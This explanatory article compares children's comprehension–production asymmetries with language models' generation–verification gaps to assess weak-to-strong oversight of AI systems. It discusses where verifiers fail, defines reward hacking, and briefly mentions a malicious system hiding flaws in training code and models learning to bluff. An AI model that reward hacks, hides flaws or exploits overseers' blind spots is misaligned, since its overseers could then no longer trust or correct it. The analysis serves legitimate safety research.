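# Comprehension before production and weak-to-strong oversight: can AI systems recognize exploits they cannot yet produce?

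## What does weak-to-strong oversight assume about recognizing and producing?

Weak-to-strong oversight means supervising a more capable AI model with a less capable overseer, either a person or another model. Several plans for doing so rely on the everyday observation that people can often judge work they could not have done themselves. Similarly, children learning to talk usually understand a word or construction before they can say it. A difference between what a learner can understand and what they can produce is called a comprehension–production asymmetry. In the less common reverse asymmetry, a child produces a form correctly before understanding it reliably.

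In the textbook example of comprehension before production, reported by the psychologists Jean Berko and Roger Brown in 1960, a child called his inflatable plastic fish a "fis". When adults asked whether it was his "fis", he said no. When they asked whether it was his "fish", he agreed, and called it his "fis" again. He could hear the difference between "s" and "sh" before he could produce it.

A language model can also judge answers it cannot produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4, at a low reasoning setting, for the final scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score and asked whether it was correct, the model accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. So on at least 38% of the games, it rejected a false score but could not supply the true one.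 The generation–verification gap is how much better a model judges answers than it produces them, on the same items and allowing for guessing.

### Recognizing, finding and producing

Producing means making something, such as an answer, a program or a working exploit. Recognizing means judging a candidate that someone has supplied. Finding means searching for a flaw when nobody has supplied a candidate, and it is harder than recognizing one. For example, a code reviewer is recognizing when asked whether a suspected bug is real, and finding when given only the program and asked what is wrong with it. Recognizing and finding can overlap, because a yes-or-no verdict on a very long program may require a lot of searching.

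Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared recognizing flaws with producing criticisms in one experiment at OpenAI. They trained the same model to answer a question, judge whether an answer contained flaws, write out a flaw, and judge whether a proposed flaw was genuine. They then used the model's yes-or-no verdicts, and separately its written criticisms, to choose the better of two answers. On summaries of a text, the verdicts led to better choices than the criticisms did, so the model seemed to detect flaws that it did not put into words. The difference stayed about the same as the models grew. On addition problems and a reading-comprehension test, the criticisms led to better choices.

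Research on children offers a parallel. *Effects of Suprasegmental Phonological Alternations on Early Word Recognition*, on how children handle changes of tone in speech, cites earlier work in which children could often identify a wrong form before they could repair it. A child can reject a form just by noticing that it does not fit what they have heard before, but to repair it they must know the correct form.

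The distinction between recognizing and finding matters because studies that compare finding with producing are often mistaken for studies of recognition. Saunders and colleagues justify assistance for human evaluators by saying that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". This compares recognizing with finding, but doesn't compare either with writing the code. Treating finding as recognizing can even reverse a result. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a paper on models that learn to bluff, cites work by Sinha and colleagues (2025) in which finding a counterexample to a wrong solution could be harder for models than solving the problem. Such a model would appear to produce better than it understands, even though nobody had tested whether it could recognize a counterexample when shown one.

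### Exploits and the verifiers that face them

Here, "exploit" means either a software exploit or a reward hack. A software exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw in software to make it do something unauthorized. A reward hack is behavior that earns a high score from a grader without doing the intended task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which proposes test settings for reward hacking, describes such hacks as shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements while violating its objective.

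Software exploits and reward hacks pose different problems for a judge. A software exploit often produces an event the judge can look for, because the program does something unauthorized when somebody runs it. Whether something is a reward hack depends on what somebody wanted, so the judge has to know the purpose of the task as well as its rules. A reward hack has also, by definition, already satisfied one grader. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* identifies the lack of automated ways to detect reward hacks as a weakness of existing approaches.

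A verifier is whatever judges an output, whether a person, a model, a test suite or a proof checker. Its hit rate is the share of bad outputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it flags. In the basketball example, GPT 5.4 had a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Measuring a verifier's performance requires both rates, because it could get a perfect hit rate by flagging everything or avoid false alarms by approving everything.

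### Why raw scores mislead

Comparing GPT 5.4's 84% correct judgments (the average of 80 and 88) with its 50% correct answers exaggerates the gap between recognizing and producing, because a judge who answers yes or no at random is right half the time, while someone who guesses at an answer is almost never right. A fairer comparison subtracts the guesser's score from the judge's, then divides by the most the judge could have gained over guessing. GPT 5.4's judgments were 34 points above chance out of a possible 50, or 68%. Compared with 50% for producing, that reduces the gap from 34 points to 18. The margins of error on the underlying figures are five to seven points, so a gap remains. Davidson and colleagues subtract the guesser's score without rescaling, which is enough to show that a verifier beats guessing but leaves a figure on a different scale from the share of correct answers.

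When few candidates are bad, overall accuracy can also rank a useless judge above a useful one. Suppose that only one score in ten is false. A judge who accepts everything would be right 90% of the time but catch none of the false scores. At the rates above, GPT 5.4 would be right about 81% of the time and catch 88% of them.

Comparing comprehension with production can also mislead when the two tests cover different sounds. *Speech processing and production in two-year-old children acquiring isiXhosa* describes a girl of two and a half learning that South African language. She named 16 pictures and pronounced nine of the words as an adult would. In a listening test she told apart all 12 pairs of similar words. A child choosing at random between two responses would do that about once in 4,000 attempts, so she was not guessing. But the two tests did not always test the same sound. She mispronounced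 the last consonant of *iwotshi*, "watch", while the listening test asked her to distinguish *iwotshi* from *idotshi*, which differ in an earlier consonant. Her perfect score therefore does not establish that she could hear the contrast she failed to produce. The fish anecdote concerns a single child, but it is clearer evidence on this point.

The difficulty of recognizing a right answer also depends on what the wrong answers are. Davidson and colleagues observe that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London" is. A high detection rate on careless errors may be weak evidence of an ability to detect errors that resemble good work, and a successful reward hack resembles good work at least closely enough to satisfy its grader.

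### What the argument for oversight needs

Scalable oversight is the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes oversight used to produce training signals from oversight at deployment, where a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. Weak-to-strong generalization, the finding that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model, belongs to the training side. It concerns what the strong model learns from flawed labels, and it does not show that the weaker model could recognize the strong model's bad work.

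Jan Leike, who worked on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, makes the case for relying on recognition in his essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). One of his five grounds for optimism is "Evaluation is easier than generation". If this principle holds, he argues, "assisted humans have an advantage over similarly smart AI generators", and people can keep supervising AI systems on harder and harder tasks. He hoped to have AI produce alignment research while humans concentrated on evaluating it.

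His evidence ranges from mathematics, where most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions easier to check than to find, to spectator sports, smartphones and job performance. The most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. This figure needs the correction for guessing as well, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on about 63% of them. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because both committees could miss the same flaw. The example shows that quick evaluation provides some information about quality, but it is weaker support for the idea that such evaluation could catch work designed to deceive.

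Leike does not treat the principle as universal. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and hardly anybody can tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog, though anybody can encrypt one. Saunders and colleagues, including Leike, list as a limitation of their method that evaluation is not always easier than generation. The principle supports oversight of a stronger model that may produce exploits only if four things are true.

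1. Recognizing is easier than producing on the task at hand. A gap on one task is poor evidence for a gap on another, because the causes differ. Davidson and colleagues separate gaps in factual memory, where recognizing a name is easier than recalling it, from gaps in computation and from gaps in taste. Nor does a gap always appear. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of faulty graders in the training of coding models, cites a result by Bandyopadhyay (2026) in which models evaluated their own answers less well than they produced them on three of four question-answering benchmarks.

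2. This holds for exploits as well as for ordinary answers. Leike concedes that inputs which somebody has constructed to mislead may be a lot harder to evaluate, though he thinks they might still be easier to evaluate than to generate. He gives the case of a flaw that a malicious system hides in training code, which a reviewer who did not know that such a flaw was possible would miss. If the code is too dangerous to run, he adds, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than discovering what is wrong with it.

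3. The gap is stable, meaning that it keeps its direction and rough size across tasks, model generations and further training. An overseer who measures a gap on this year's model and relies on it for next year's is assuming as much. In a later essay, *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike points out that people can still read and understand what models write, and that many current methods would not work the same way once they cannot. He is more optimistic there than he was in 2022, but he calls the oversight of models beyond that point an unsolved problem.

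4. The gap is wide enough to cover the difference in ability between overseer and overseen. Leike's own sentence limits the advantage to "similarly smart" generators. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also cites work from 2025 in which stronger models made errors that verifiers found harder to detect, across mathematics, factual knowledge and language reasoning. If that is general, the demands on the overseer rise with every improvement in the model it oversees.

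### One learner or two

The fourth condition has no counterpart in children, and this is the main limit of the comparison with them. The child with the fish was a single learner whose hearing was ahead of his speech, but in oversight the two abilities belong to different learners. The overseer has to recognize what a more capable system can produce, and the gap between what the overseer itself can recognize and produce is only part of that. Roughly, the overseer's margin equals its own gap minus the stronger model's lead in production. This formula is schematic, because skill at judging and skill at making are rarely measured on a common scale. An overseer with a negative margin may also still catch some errors, provided that its blind spots differ from the model's. The basketball figures and the gaps that Saunders and colleagues measured are both gaps within one learner, and such gaps, however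 well established, do not settle whether an overseer can recognize what a stronger model produces.

The comparison also depends on why comprehension comes before production. The usual explanation for "fis" is that the child's speech muscles need practice. If that is the only cause, there is little reason to expect the same order in language models, which have no muscles. In *Language production is harder than comprehension for children and language models*, Hu, Tan and colleagues investigate whether the asymmetry comes instead from the structure of the two tasks. If it does, the comparison is better supported, at least for ordinary language.

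Children understand words before they can say them, but extending this pattern to exploits remains an analogy. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether models can recognize software exploits or reward hacks before they can produce them. The nearest work is probably *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026), which connects research on children's comprehension and production with the use of language models as judges. It studies pragmatics, the use of language in context, and draws attention to the psycholinguistic point that listeners can succeed by relying on context and rules of thumb, whereas speakers have to build the sentence. This matters for exploits because a judge that relies on such cues may do well on ordinary answers and fail on a reward hack that supplies the same cues.

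## Do children always understand a form before they can produce it?

Children usually understand a form before they can produce it, but not always. One-year-olds understand far more words than they say, and infants respond to some sentence patterns well before they use them. Yet Dutch and English two-year-olds put words in the right order more reliably than they interpret the order in other people's sentences, and five-year-olds misunderstand pronouns that they use correctly. Researchers disagree about how much the tests affect whether comprehension or production appears to come first, because it is hard to make comprehension and production tests equally demanding.

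### First words

The evidence that comprehension comes before production is strongest for early vocabulary. *Early lexical development* (Benedict, 1979) compared the first 50 words that eight infants understood with the first 50 that they said. The infants began to understand words at around nine months and to speak at around 12 months. They understood 50 words by 13 months but did not say 50 until 18 months.

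Most larger studies of early vocabulary ask parents which words their child understands and which the child says. Bates (1993), in *Comprehension and Production in Early Language Development*, describes interviews with the parents of 27 infants. At 13 months, the infants understood an average of 48 words and said 12. Twelve of the Mandarin-learning infants in *Early acquisition of complex syntax in Mandarin-speaking infants*, aged 13 to 16 months, understood an average of 42 words and said nine. In *Moderating Effects of Early Pointing on Developmental Trajectories of Word Comprehension*, a study of 77 infants, 15-month-olds understood about 51% of the words on a standard checklist and said about 6%. Three months later, they understood 61% and said 17%.

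The gap between comprehension and production varies from child to child and between kinds of word. In a sample of 659 children aged 8 to 16 months, Bates reports that a significant number understood 150 words or more but said very little. For *Production Is Only Half the Story*, Alcock (2017) interviewed the parents of 208 infants who were hearing one of two East African languages. Verbs made up about 15% of the first words the infants understood but less than 10% of the first words they said, so the gap was wider for verbs than for nouns.

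The largest comparison, *Basic language comprehension and production* (Bornstein and Hendricks, 2012), used survey data on 101,250 children aged two to nine in 16 developing countries and found comprehension only slightly ahead of production. Age probably explains much of the difference from the infant studies. Scores on both abilities levelled off at about five, so many of the children had already mastered what the survey measured. Comprehension also led among the 38,845 children aged two to four. The survey covered basic language ability, so it cannot show whether a child understood a particular word before saying it.

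### Sentences

For grammar, the classic study is one that Colin Fraser, Ursula Bellugi and Roger Brown published in 1963. (Brown had also reported the "fis" anecdote.) Whitehurst and Vasta (1975), in *Is Language Acquired Through Imitation?*, describe the design. The researchers tested three-year-olds on ten grammatical contrasts, each with two sentences and two matching pictures. One pair was "The girl shows the dog the cat" and "The girl shows the cat the dog". Each child did three tasks:

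- In the imitation task, the child repeated each sentence after the experimenter.
- In the comprehension task, the child heard both sentences, saw both pictures, and then pointed to the picture that matched each sentence.
- In the production task, the child heard both sentences and saw both pictures without being told which went with which, and then described each picture.

On all ten contrasts, the children did best at imitation and worst at production. Kenneth Lovell and E. M. Dixon found the same order in 1967 among children aged two to six, and among six- and seven-year-olds with intellectual disabilities.

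The high imitation scores are a reason for caution about production data in general, because a child can repeat a sentence without understanding it. But when a sentence is too long to parrot, imitation can reveal understanding that the child's own speech does not. Whitehurst and Vasta give the example of a child who heard "John who cried came to my party" and repeated it as "John cried and he came to my party". The child kept the meaning but replaced a construction too advanced to reproduce.

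Fernald (1972), in *Control of grammar in imitation, comprehension, and production*, reanalysed the 1963 study and found that its scoring rules had inflated the number of errors in the production task, and so the apparent advantage for comprehension. He then repeated the experiment. Children did better on comprehension under the original scoring, but with the flaw corrected, their scores on the two tasks did not differ significantly. The best-known experiment on the question is therefore poor evidence that three-year-olds understand grammar before they produce it, though Fernald's result doesn't prove that the two abilities were equal.

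Better evidence comes from younger children and an easier test. In the preferential-looking method, an infant sees two videos and hears a sentence that matches one of them. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff played 17-month-olds sentences such as "Where is Cookie Monster washing Big Bird?" One video showed Cookie Monster washing Big Bird and the other the reverse. The infants looked longer at the matching video, although few children of that age can produce a full sentence. According to Bates, this line of work settled the question for several aspects of phrases and sentences, which children understood weeks or months before they produced them.

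She also notes that researchers could get only four to six useful trials per contrast from each child, and that about a third of the children did not show the expected pattern. A child who looks at the right video on four trials out of six could easily be doing so by chance. The method can therefore show that a group of infants is sensitive to word order, but not which infants are.

The clearest proof that comprehension can develop without production is a case Eric Lenneberg reported in 1962, of a boy who was physically unable to speak but understood the grammatical complexities of speech. The case doesn't show that children must understand a form before they can produce it, and the reverse asymmetries suggest that they can produce some forms correctly without understanding them.

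### When production comes first

The most closely studied case in which production seems to come before comprehension concerns word order. In 1975 Robin Chapman and Jon Miller asked English-speaking children aged 20 to 32 months to act out sentences with toys. The children did well when the sentence described a living thing acting on an object. They acted out sentences such as "The boat is pulling the girl" correctly only about half the time, and when they were wrong, they made the girl pull the boat. When the same children described events that the experimenter acted out, they used the correct word order more than 80% of the time.

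In *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions*, Cannizzaro and Hendriks (2020) repeated the comparison in Dutch with an easier comprehension test. They tested 15 two-year-olds and 17 three-year-olds on 16 sentences in which animals and vehicles pushed or pulled one another. In the comprehension task, the child heard a sentence and pointed to one of two moving pictures, which differed only in who pushed or pulled whom. In the production task, the child saw one of these pictures and described it to a puppet whose eyes were closed.

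| Age group | Correct in comprehension | Correct in production |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year-olds | 54% | 81% |
| Three-year-olds | 70% | 92% |

Guessing does not explain this gap. A child who pointed at random would be right half the time, as would one who ordered the two nouns at random. Correcting both scores for guessing widens the gap, to 8% versus 62% for the two-year-olds and 40% versus 84% for the three-year-olds.

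The result for two-year-olds is shaky, though, because ten of the 15 did not give enough usable descriptions. Their production score comes from the other five, who may have been the better speakers. The case for a reverse asymmetry in this experiment therefore rests mainly on the three-year-olds.

Agreement between subject and verb is a second example. In "she walks" and "they walk", the form of the verb shows whether one person is walking or several. Children in several languages use such forms correctly in everyday speech, but before the age of five they do not understand them when the verb form is the only cue. Verhagen and Blom (2014), in *Asymmetries in the acquisition of subject-verb agreement in Dutch*, used the same materials to test both comprehension and production in Dutch two- and three-year-olds. The children chose a picture to match a sentence in the comprehension task and completed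 a sentence in the production task. In comprehension, both age groups beat chance on plural verbs but not on singular ones. They did slightly better in production, but the difference was much smaller than earlier studies had assumed.

Some Turkish verb endings show how the speaker knows about an event, for instance by seeing it or hearing about it from someone else. Ünal and Papafragou (2016), in *Production–comprehension asymmetries and the acquisition of evidential morphology*, found that Turkish children aged three to six used these endings accurately but had difficulty understanding them. The difficulty persisted when the researchers changed the comprehension task, so it is less likely to be the result of one badly designed test.

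Children have trouble with pronouns even later. *Asymmetries between Language Production and Comprehension* (Hendriks, 2014) discusses the finding that English- and Dutch-speaking five-year-olds use pronouns correctly but often misinterpret them in other people's speech. A typical error is to take "Mama Bear is washing her" to mean that Mama Bear is washing herself, though the same child would say "herself" when describing a bear washing herself.

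For some forms the order is still unclear. English and Dutch speakers stress a word to mark it as the new or important part of a sentence, and studies of four- and five-year-olds have had conflicting results on whether children learn to use or understand this stress first. Chen and van den Bergh (2025), in *The Production-Comprehension Relationship in the Acquisition of Prosodic Focus Marking*, tested 71 Dutch children aged four to eight. Children who understood the stress better also used it better when the important word came at the start of a sentence, but not when it came at the end. The relationship also differed between children with adult-like comprehension and those without it.

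### How much depends on the test

In *Comprehension and production in language acquisition*, Clark, Hutcheson and Van Buren (1974) observed that many people believed comprehension developed first even though researchers knew little about it. The belief is hard to test because a child can appear to understand a form by relying on other clues, and a child who does understand it can fail because the task is too demanding.

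The first error is especially likely in parents' reports. Bates notes that parents see what their child understands in context, with help from gestures, tone of voice and familiar routines. A child who fetches a cup when a parent points at it and says "cup" may not know the word. At about 16 months, when the child seems to understand almost everything, parents also lose track of what the child understands.

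Laboratory tests remove many of those clues but underestimate what young children know. The 13-month-olds whose parents said they understood 48 words scored barely above chance when researchers asked them to pick out familiar objects from sets of three. They also said fewer than two different words, on average, in two hours of observation, although their parents reported 12. There is some reason to trust the parents, because their reports of comprehension at 13 months predicted the children's scores on a standard vocabulary test at 28 months, while the laboratory comprehension scores did not.

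The vocabulary gap also appears when children are tested directly, not only in parents' reports. *Lexical development of noun and predicate comprehension and production in isiZulu* used a picture test with children learning isiZulu, a South African language, and found comprehension ahead of production. Lucky guesses can raise comprehension scores on such a test, but the gap is probably real because it appears in both parents' reports and direct tests, and in many languages.

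Studies that report reverse asymmetries may have underestimated comprehension and overestimated production. Acting out a sentence with toys requires a child to remember it, plan a movement and ignore more interesting things to do with the toys. Children may also repeat memorized phrases without knowing the grammar behind them. Bates and other critics of the early word-order studies have argued that these two effects could create an asymmetry where none exists.

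Cannizzaro and Hendriks designed their experiment to meet both objections. Children could not succeed in the production task by repeating a sentence they had heard. To make comprehension easier, the researchers added a task in which the children only had to watch two pictures while a sentence played. If pointing had been the obstacle, the children should have looked at the correct picture. They showed only a weak preference for it. Their looks to it never exceeded 60% during the three seconds the researchers analysed, compared with almost 80% for adults. However, the adults were doing a different task, and three-year-olds may find just watching too dull to hold their attention.

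Seventeen-month-olds seem to understand word order in one experiment, while three-year-olds often get it wrong in another. The difference may come from the sentences used. In the first experiment, Cookie Monster and Big Bird are equally plausible washers, so word order is the only clue to who is washing whom. In the second, a car pushes a cow, so word order conflicts with the expectation that animals act on objects. Whether comprehension or production of word order comes first therefore depends partly on which sentences a researcher chooses.

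When Verhagen and Blom used the same materials to test comprehension and production, most of the asymmetry they expected from earlier studies disappeared. This suggests that a mismatch between tests can have a large effect on the measured asymmetry.

### Why one ability runs ahead of the other

The usual explanation for why comprehension comes first is that speaking makes physical demands that listening does not. This fits the "fis" anecdote and Lenneberg's patient, but it cannot explain why production sometimes comes first, and it may not be the main reason for the lag even in early words. Bates describes studies of children who suffered brain injuries before six months of age. Those with the most severe and lasting delays in speaking had injuries that extended into the left rear of the cortex, an area she associates with processing sensory detail. Their comprehension did not show the same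 delay.

She suggests that saying a word requires a more detailed memory of its sound than understanding it does. In her example, a 14-month-old is at the zoo when her father points and says "look at the giraffes!" The child can learn what he means after catching only "uh-RA", because the animals are in front of her. When she says "uh-RA" to her mother at home, her mother doesn't understand. To be understood, the child needs the parts of the word she could ignore at the zoo.

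A listener has to recognize a word and recall what it stands for, while a speaker has to recall the word itself. This explanation is based partly on memory and partly on the structure of the task. Hu and colleagues test explanations of the second kind in language models.

Sometimes the listener has the harder task. Ünal and Papafragou propose that Turkish children struggle with other people's verb endings because they find it hard to work out what other people know and how they know it, whereas a speaker only has to consult their own experience. This is supported by tasks without language, in which the children also had difficulty reasoning about another person's evidence but not about their own. Oversight can put a judge in a similar position, because they often have to infer how someone else arrived at an answer.

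Pronouns may pose a related problem. An adult who hears "Mama Bear is washing her" can reason that a speaker who meant Mama Bear would have said "herself". The listener has to consider what else the speaker could have said, while a child who is speaking only has to choose the right word for a meaning already in mind.

### One grammar, two results

The explanations so far rely on something besides the child's knowledge of grammar, such as muscle control, memory or insight into other minds. Optimality theory, a framework in linguistics, offers an account in which grammar alone can lead children to understand a form before they produce it, or the reverse. It treats a grammar as a ranked list of constraints. Speakers and listeners choose the option that best satisfies the constraints, and when two conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority. Languages rank the same constraints differently,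 and children gradually learn the ranking of their own language.

Cannizzaro and Hendriks use two constraints to explain the word-order errors. The word-order constraint requires the subject to come before the object. The animacy constraint requires the subject to be more animate than the object, with humans above animals and animals above things. In adult Dutch and English, word order ranks higher. Suppose that a young child ranks animacy higher instead.

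The child hears "The car is pushing the cow" and has to choose a meaning. The reading in which the car pushes the cow satisfies the word-order constraint but violates the animacy constraint, and the reading in which the cow pushes the car does the reverse. Because the child ranks animacy higher, they decide that the cow is pushing the car. An adult, who ranks word order higher, makes the opposite choice.

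Now the child sees a car pushing a cow and has to describe it. The meaning is fixed, so the car is the subject whichever noun comes first. Both orders therefore violate the animacy constraint equally, and only the word order constraint distinguishes them. The child follows it and correctly says "The car is pushing the cow".

| Child's task | Option | Satisfies animacy? | Satisfies word order? | Child's choice |
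|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret "The car is pushing the cow" | The car pushes the cow | No | Yes | |
| | The cow pushes the car | Yes | No | Chosen, wrongly |
| Describe a car pushing a cow | Put the car first | No | Yes | Chosen, correctly |
| | Put the cow first | No | No | |

Paul Smolensky argued in 1996 that the same reasoning can yield comprehension before production. For the child who said "fis", one constraint might forbid the difficult sound "sh", and a lower-ranked one might require a word's pronunciation to match the form in memory. When the child speaks, the ban on "sh" takes priority, so he says "fis". When he listens, the adult has already chosen the sounds, so the ban cannot help him decide which word the adult means. He relies only on the match with his memory and recognizes "fish".

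An animacy constraint has some support beyond the children's errors. In Awtuw, a language of Papua New Guinea, listeners take the most animate noun as the subject unless it carries an ending that marks it as the object. A Dutch child who ranks animacy first would be following something close to this rule. The account also predicts that children will interpret sentences more accurately when the subject is animate and when the object is inanimate, and the Dutch children did. A task that was simply too hard should have lowered scores on all the sentences. But a confused child who guessed that animals usually do the pushing would make the same errors without any such constraint in the grammar.

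The simple version of the account also doesn't fit the results exactly. When both nouns are animals or both are vehicles, the animacy constraint favours neither meaning, and word order should lead the child to the right meaning. A child who always ranked animacy first would therefore be right on three of the four types of sentence, or 75% of the time. The three-year-olds came close, at 70%, but the two-year-olds scored 54%, so something else must have contributed to their errors. A ranking that is still shifting might make answers less consistent, as might lapses of attention. The children also produced the correct order more often when the subject was animate, although animacy should not affect production under this account.

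These difficulties leave the cause of the reverse asymmetries open, but the asymmetries remain. Children usually understand a form before they can produce it, especially with first words, where comprehension leads by months. This order is not a general law of learning, and the size of the lead depends on the form and the test. A child's understanding of one construction is therefore weak evidence about whether comprehension or production will come first for another.

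## Do language models learn to recognize answers before they can produce them?

Language models usually learn to recognize a new fact before they can state it, and with later training they lose the ability to state it before they lose the ability to recognize it. The gap is often temporary, because a model that has seen a fact enough times can do both. Outside factual memory, the evidence is mixed. Several reported gaps almost disappear once the scores are corrected for guessing, and some recent models choose the right word more reliably than they judge whether a sentence uses the right word.

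### Why recognition might come first

Hu and colleagues looked for the asymmetry between comprehension and production in language models, which have no mouth to control and no wish to communicate. They found it both in models trained on text alone and in models trained on text and images. The asymmetry was smaller after more training, much as it shrinks in children over time. It was also larger for predicates, such as verbs, than for nouns, as Alcock found in infants.

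The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the structure of the two tasks. To say "ball", a speaker has to choose it from all the words they know, while a listener who hears it usually has to choose among only a few options, such as the objects in the room. The result shows that this difference can produce an asymmetry without muscles or motives, though both may still play a part in children.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) explains how the same difference arises inside a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word. Suppose the right word has a probability of 5%, a common wrong word has 10%, and two rarer wrong words have 1% each. If the model has to complete the sentence itself, it will usually produce a wrong word. If it has to choose between the right word and the two rare ones, it will pick the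 right one. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but when the model is choosing, the right word only has to be more probable than the other options. If the common wrong word were one of those options, the model would pick it instead.

Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models on grids of digits with a missing entry and on trick questions. In one such question, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the production test, the model wrote an answer. In the choice test, the researchers checked whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. They also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. On the digit grids, it could choose the right answer earlier in training than it could produce it.

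Part of the gap in the weakest models may come from guessing, because Hu and Frank did not subtract the score a model would get by guessing. On the trick questions, small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave much higher probabilities to odd answers that were neither. These models get credit for choosing correctly without having solved the problem.

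Hu and Frank found that models generally did worse when asked which of two sentences was more grammatical than when the researchers checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability. An overseer has to give a verdict, often on a single output with no alternative, so success at choosing between options may overstate how well a model would do as an overseer.

### Three kinds of gap and how to measure them

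Davidson and colleagues argue that researchers use the term "generation–verification gap" for at least three different things:

- A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognizing it. Researchers can score both abilities objectively and trace them to particular training sentences.
- A computational gap arises when checking a solution takes less work than finding one. Researchers can still score the answers objectively, but the ability seems to draw on a large number of scattered training examples.
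- An aesthetic gap is the difference between appreciating good work and making it. Language models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it, but nobody has an objective measure of the quality.

Their experiments concern only facts, while recognizing a software exploit is closer to the computational case.

In simplified notation, let *G* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Let *A* be the share of true answers that it accepts, *R* the share of false answers that it rejects, and α the share of proposed answers that are false. The verification score *V*, and the version corrected for guessing, *V*′, are:

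*V* = (1 − α) × *A* + α × *R*

*V*′ = *V* − max(α, 1 − α)

The second formula subtracts the score of a judge who always gives the likelier verdict. For the basketball games, where *A* is 0.80 and *R* is 0.88, *V*′ equals GPT 5.4's 34-point margin over chance when half the proposed scores are false. *V*′ falls quickly as the mix becomes less even, and GPT 5.4 does better than that judge only when between about 19% and 87% of the proposed scores are false.

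A second pair of formulas covers a model that checks its own answers. The share of false answers is 1 − *G*, and the gain from checking is the model's verification score on its own answers minus *G*. A model that accepts everything it writes has a gain of zero, as it should. But a model that is right 10% of the time and rejects everything it writes scores 90% on verification, a gain of 80 points, even though it never distinguishes good answers from bad. A large gain alone is therefore poor evidence that a weak model can judge answers.

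### Teaching models invented facts

Nobody outside the companies that train large models knows how often a given fact appears in the training data. To control how often models saw each fact, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts and wrote ten sentences stating each one. One invented fact was that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease named "Blue Striped Axzazari". They trained eight open models on these sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families. The smaller models had 3 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the larger ones had 11 to 14 billion.

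The researchers trained the models only on statements, not questions. They then asked the models to name the cure, accept the right cure and reject a wrong one. To counter any tendency to say yes, they asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cured real diseases such as malaria. Scores on those questions stayed close to their starting level, so the models had not just learned to accept any sentence containing "Hoibalbali".

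In all eight models, verification improved before production. At some points a model could judge answers well above chance but produce almost none of them. The gap usually closed with more training, though one of the smaller models, Phi-4 Mini, kept a gap throughout. The usual measure of training progress, the model's error in predicting its training text, fell steadily and did not show when the gap opened or closed, so finding the gap required testing both abilities.

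These models could already answer questions and judge statements before the experiment began, so the result concerns the order in which a trained model picks up new facts. It doesn't show whether a model first learns to judge or to answer, which would be closer to the case of a child learning to talk.

Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher point in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts. The gap between verification and production could therefore reopen after it had closed, and a model could still recognize a fact that it could no longer state.

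The researchers also changed facts by rewriting every training sentence about a fact to give a new answer, then training the models on the new versions. The models switched to producing the new answer and almost never gave the old one. When asked to judge answers, however, they accepted both. No training sentence had said that the old answer was now wrong. Anyone who tested only production would have concluded that the update had worked, even though the models would still have confirmed the old answer if a user proposed it.

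GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models show traces of the same problem with real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked them whether a song held a certain position in a certain week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The models rejected a wrong song less often if it had held that position in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs that had held the position just one week away.

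### Real facts in commercial models

Davidson and colleagues tested models on three sets of real numbers from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. They expected the share index to have the most coverage in the training data and the lottery the least. On the least covered facts, the models could neither produce nor judge answers. With more coverage they could judge answers but not produce them, and with the most coverage they could do both. The models never reached the last stage on lottery numbers for any year.

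Coverage here is an estimate, and a set of lottery numbers may be harder to remember than a single closing price. But this difference in format cannot explain why, within each dataset, the models moved through the stages in the same order from older events to more recent ones.

The three stages may also explain an earlier negative result. Song and colleagues (2025) found no gap for a Qwen 2 model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the facts were common enough in the training data for the model to have learned both to recognize and to produce the answers. Nobody has checked how often the model saw those facts, so this is a conjecture.

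The basketball scores from around 2013 fall in the middle stage. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a game, and Alice is right. GPT 5.4 gives the right score half the time when asked for it. They can instead ask it to judge each of their answers, which has four possible outcomes.

| Answers that GPT 5.4 accepts | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice's, which is right | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
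| Only Bob's, which is wrong | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Neither | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

A judge that tossed a coin to accept or reject each answer would accept only Alice's 25% of the time. When GPT 5.4 accepts exactly one answer, that answer is right about 97% of the time, but in more than a quarter of disputes it accepts both or neither.

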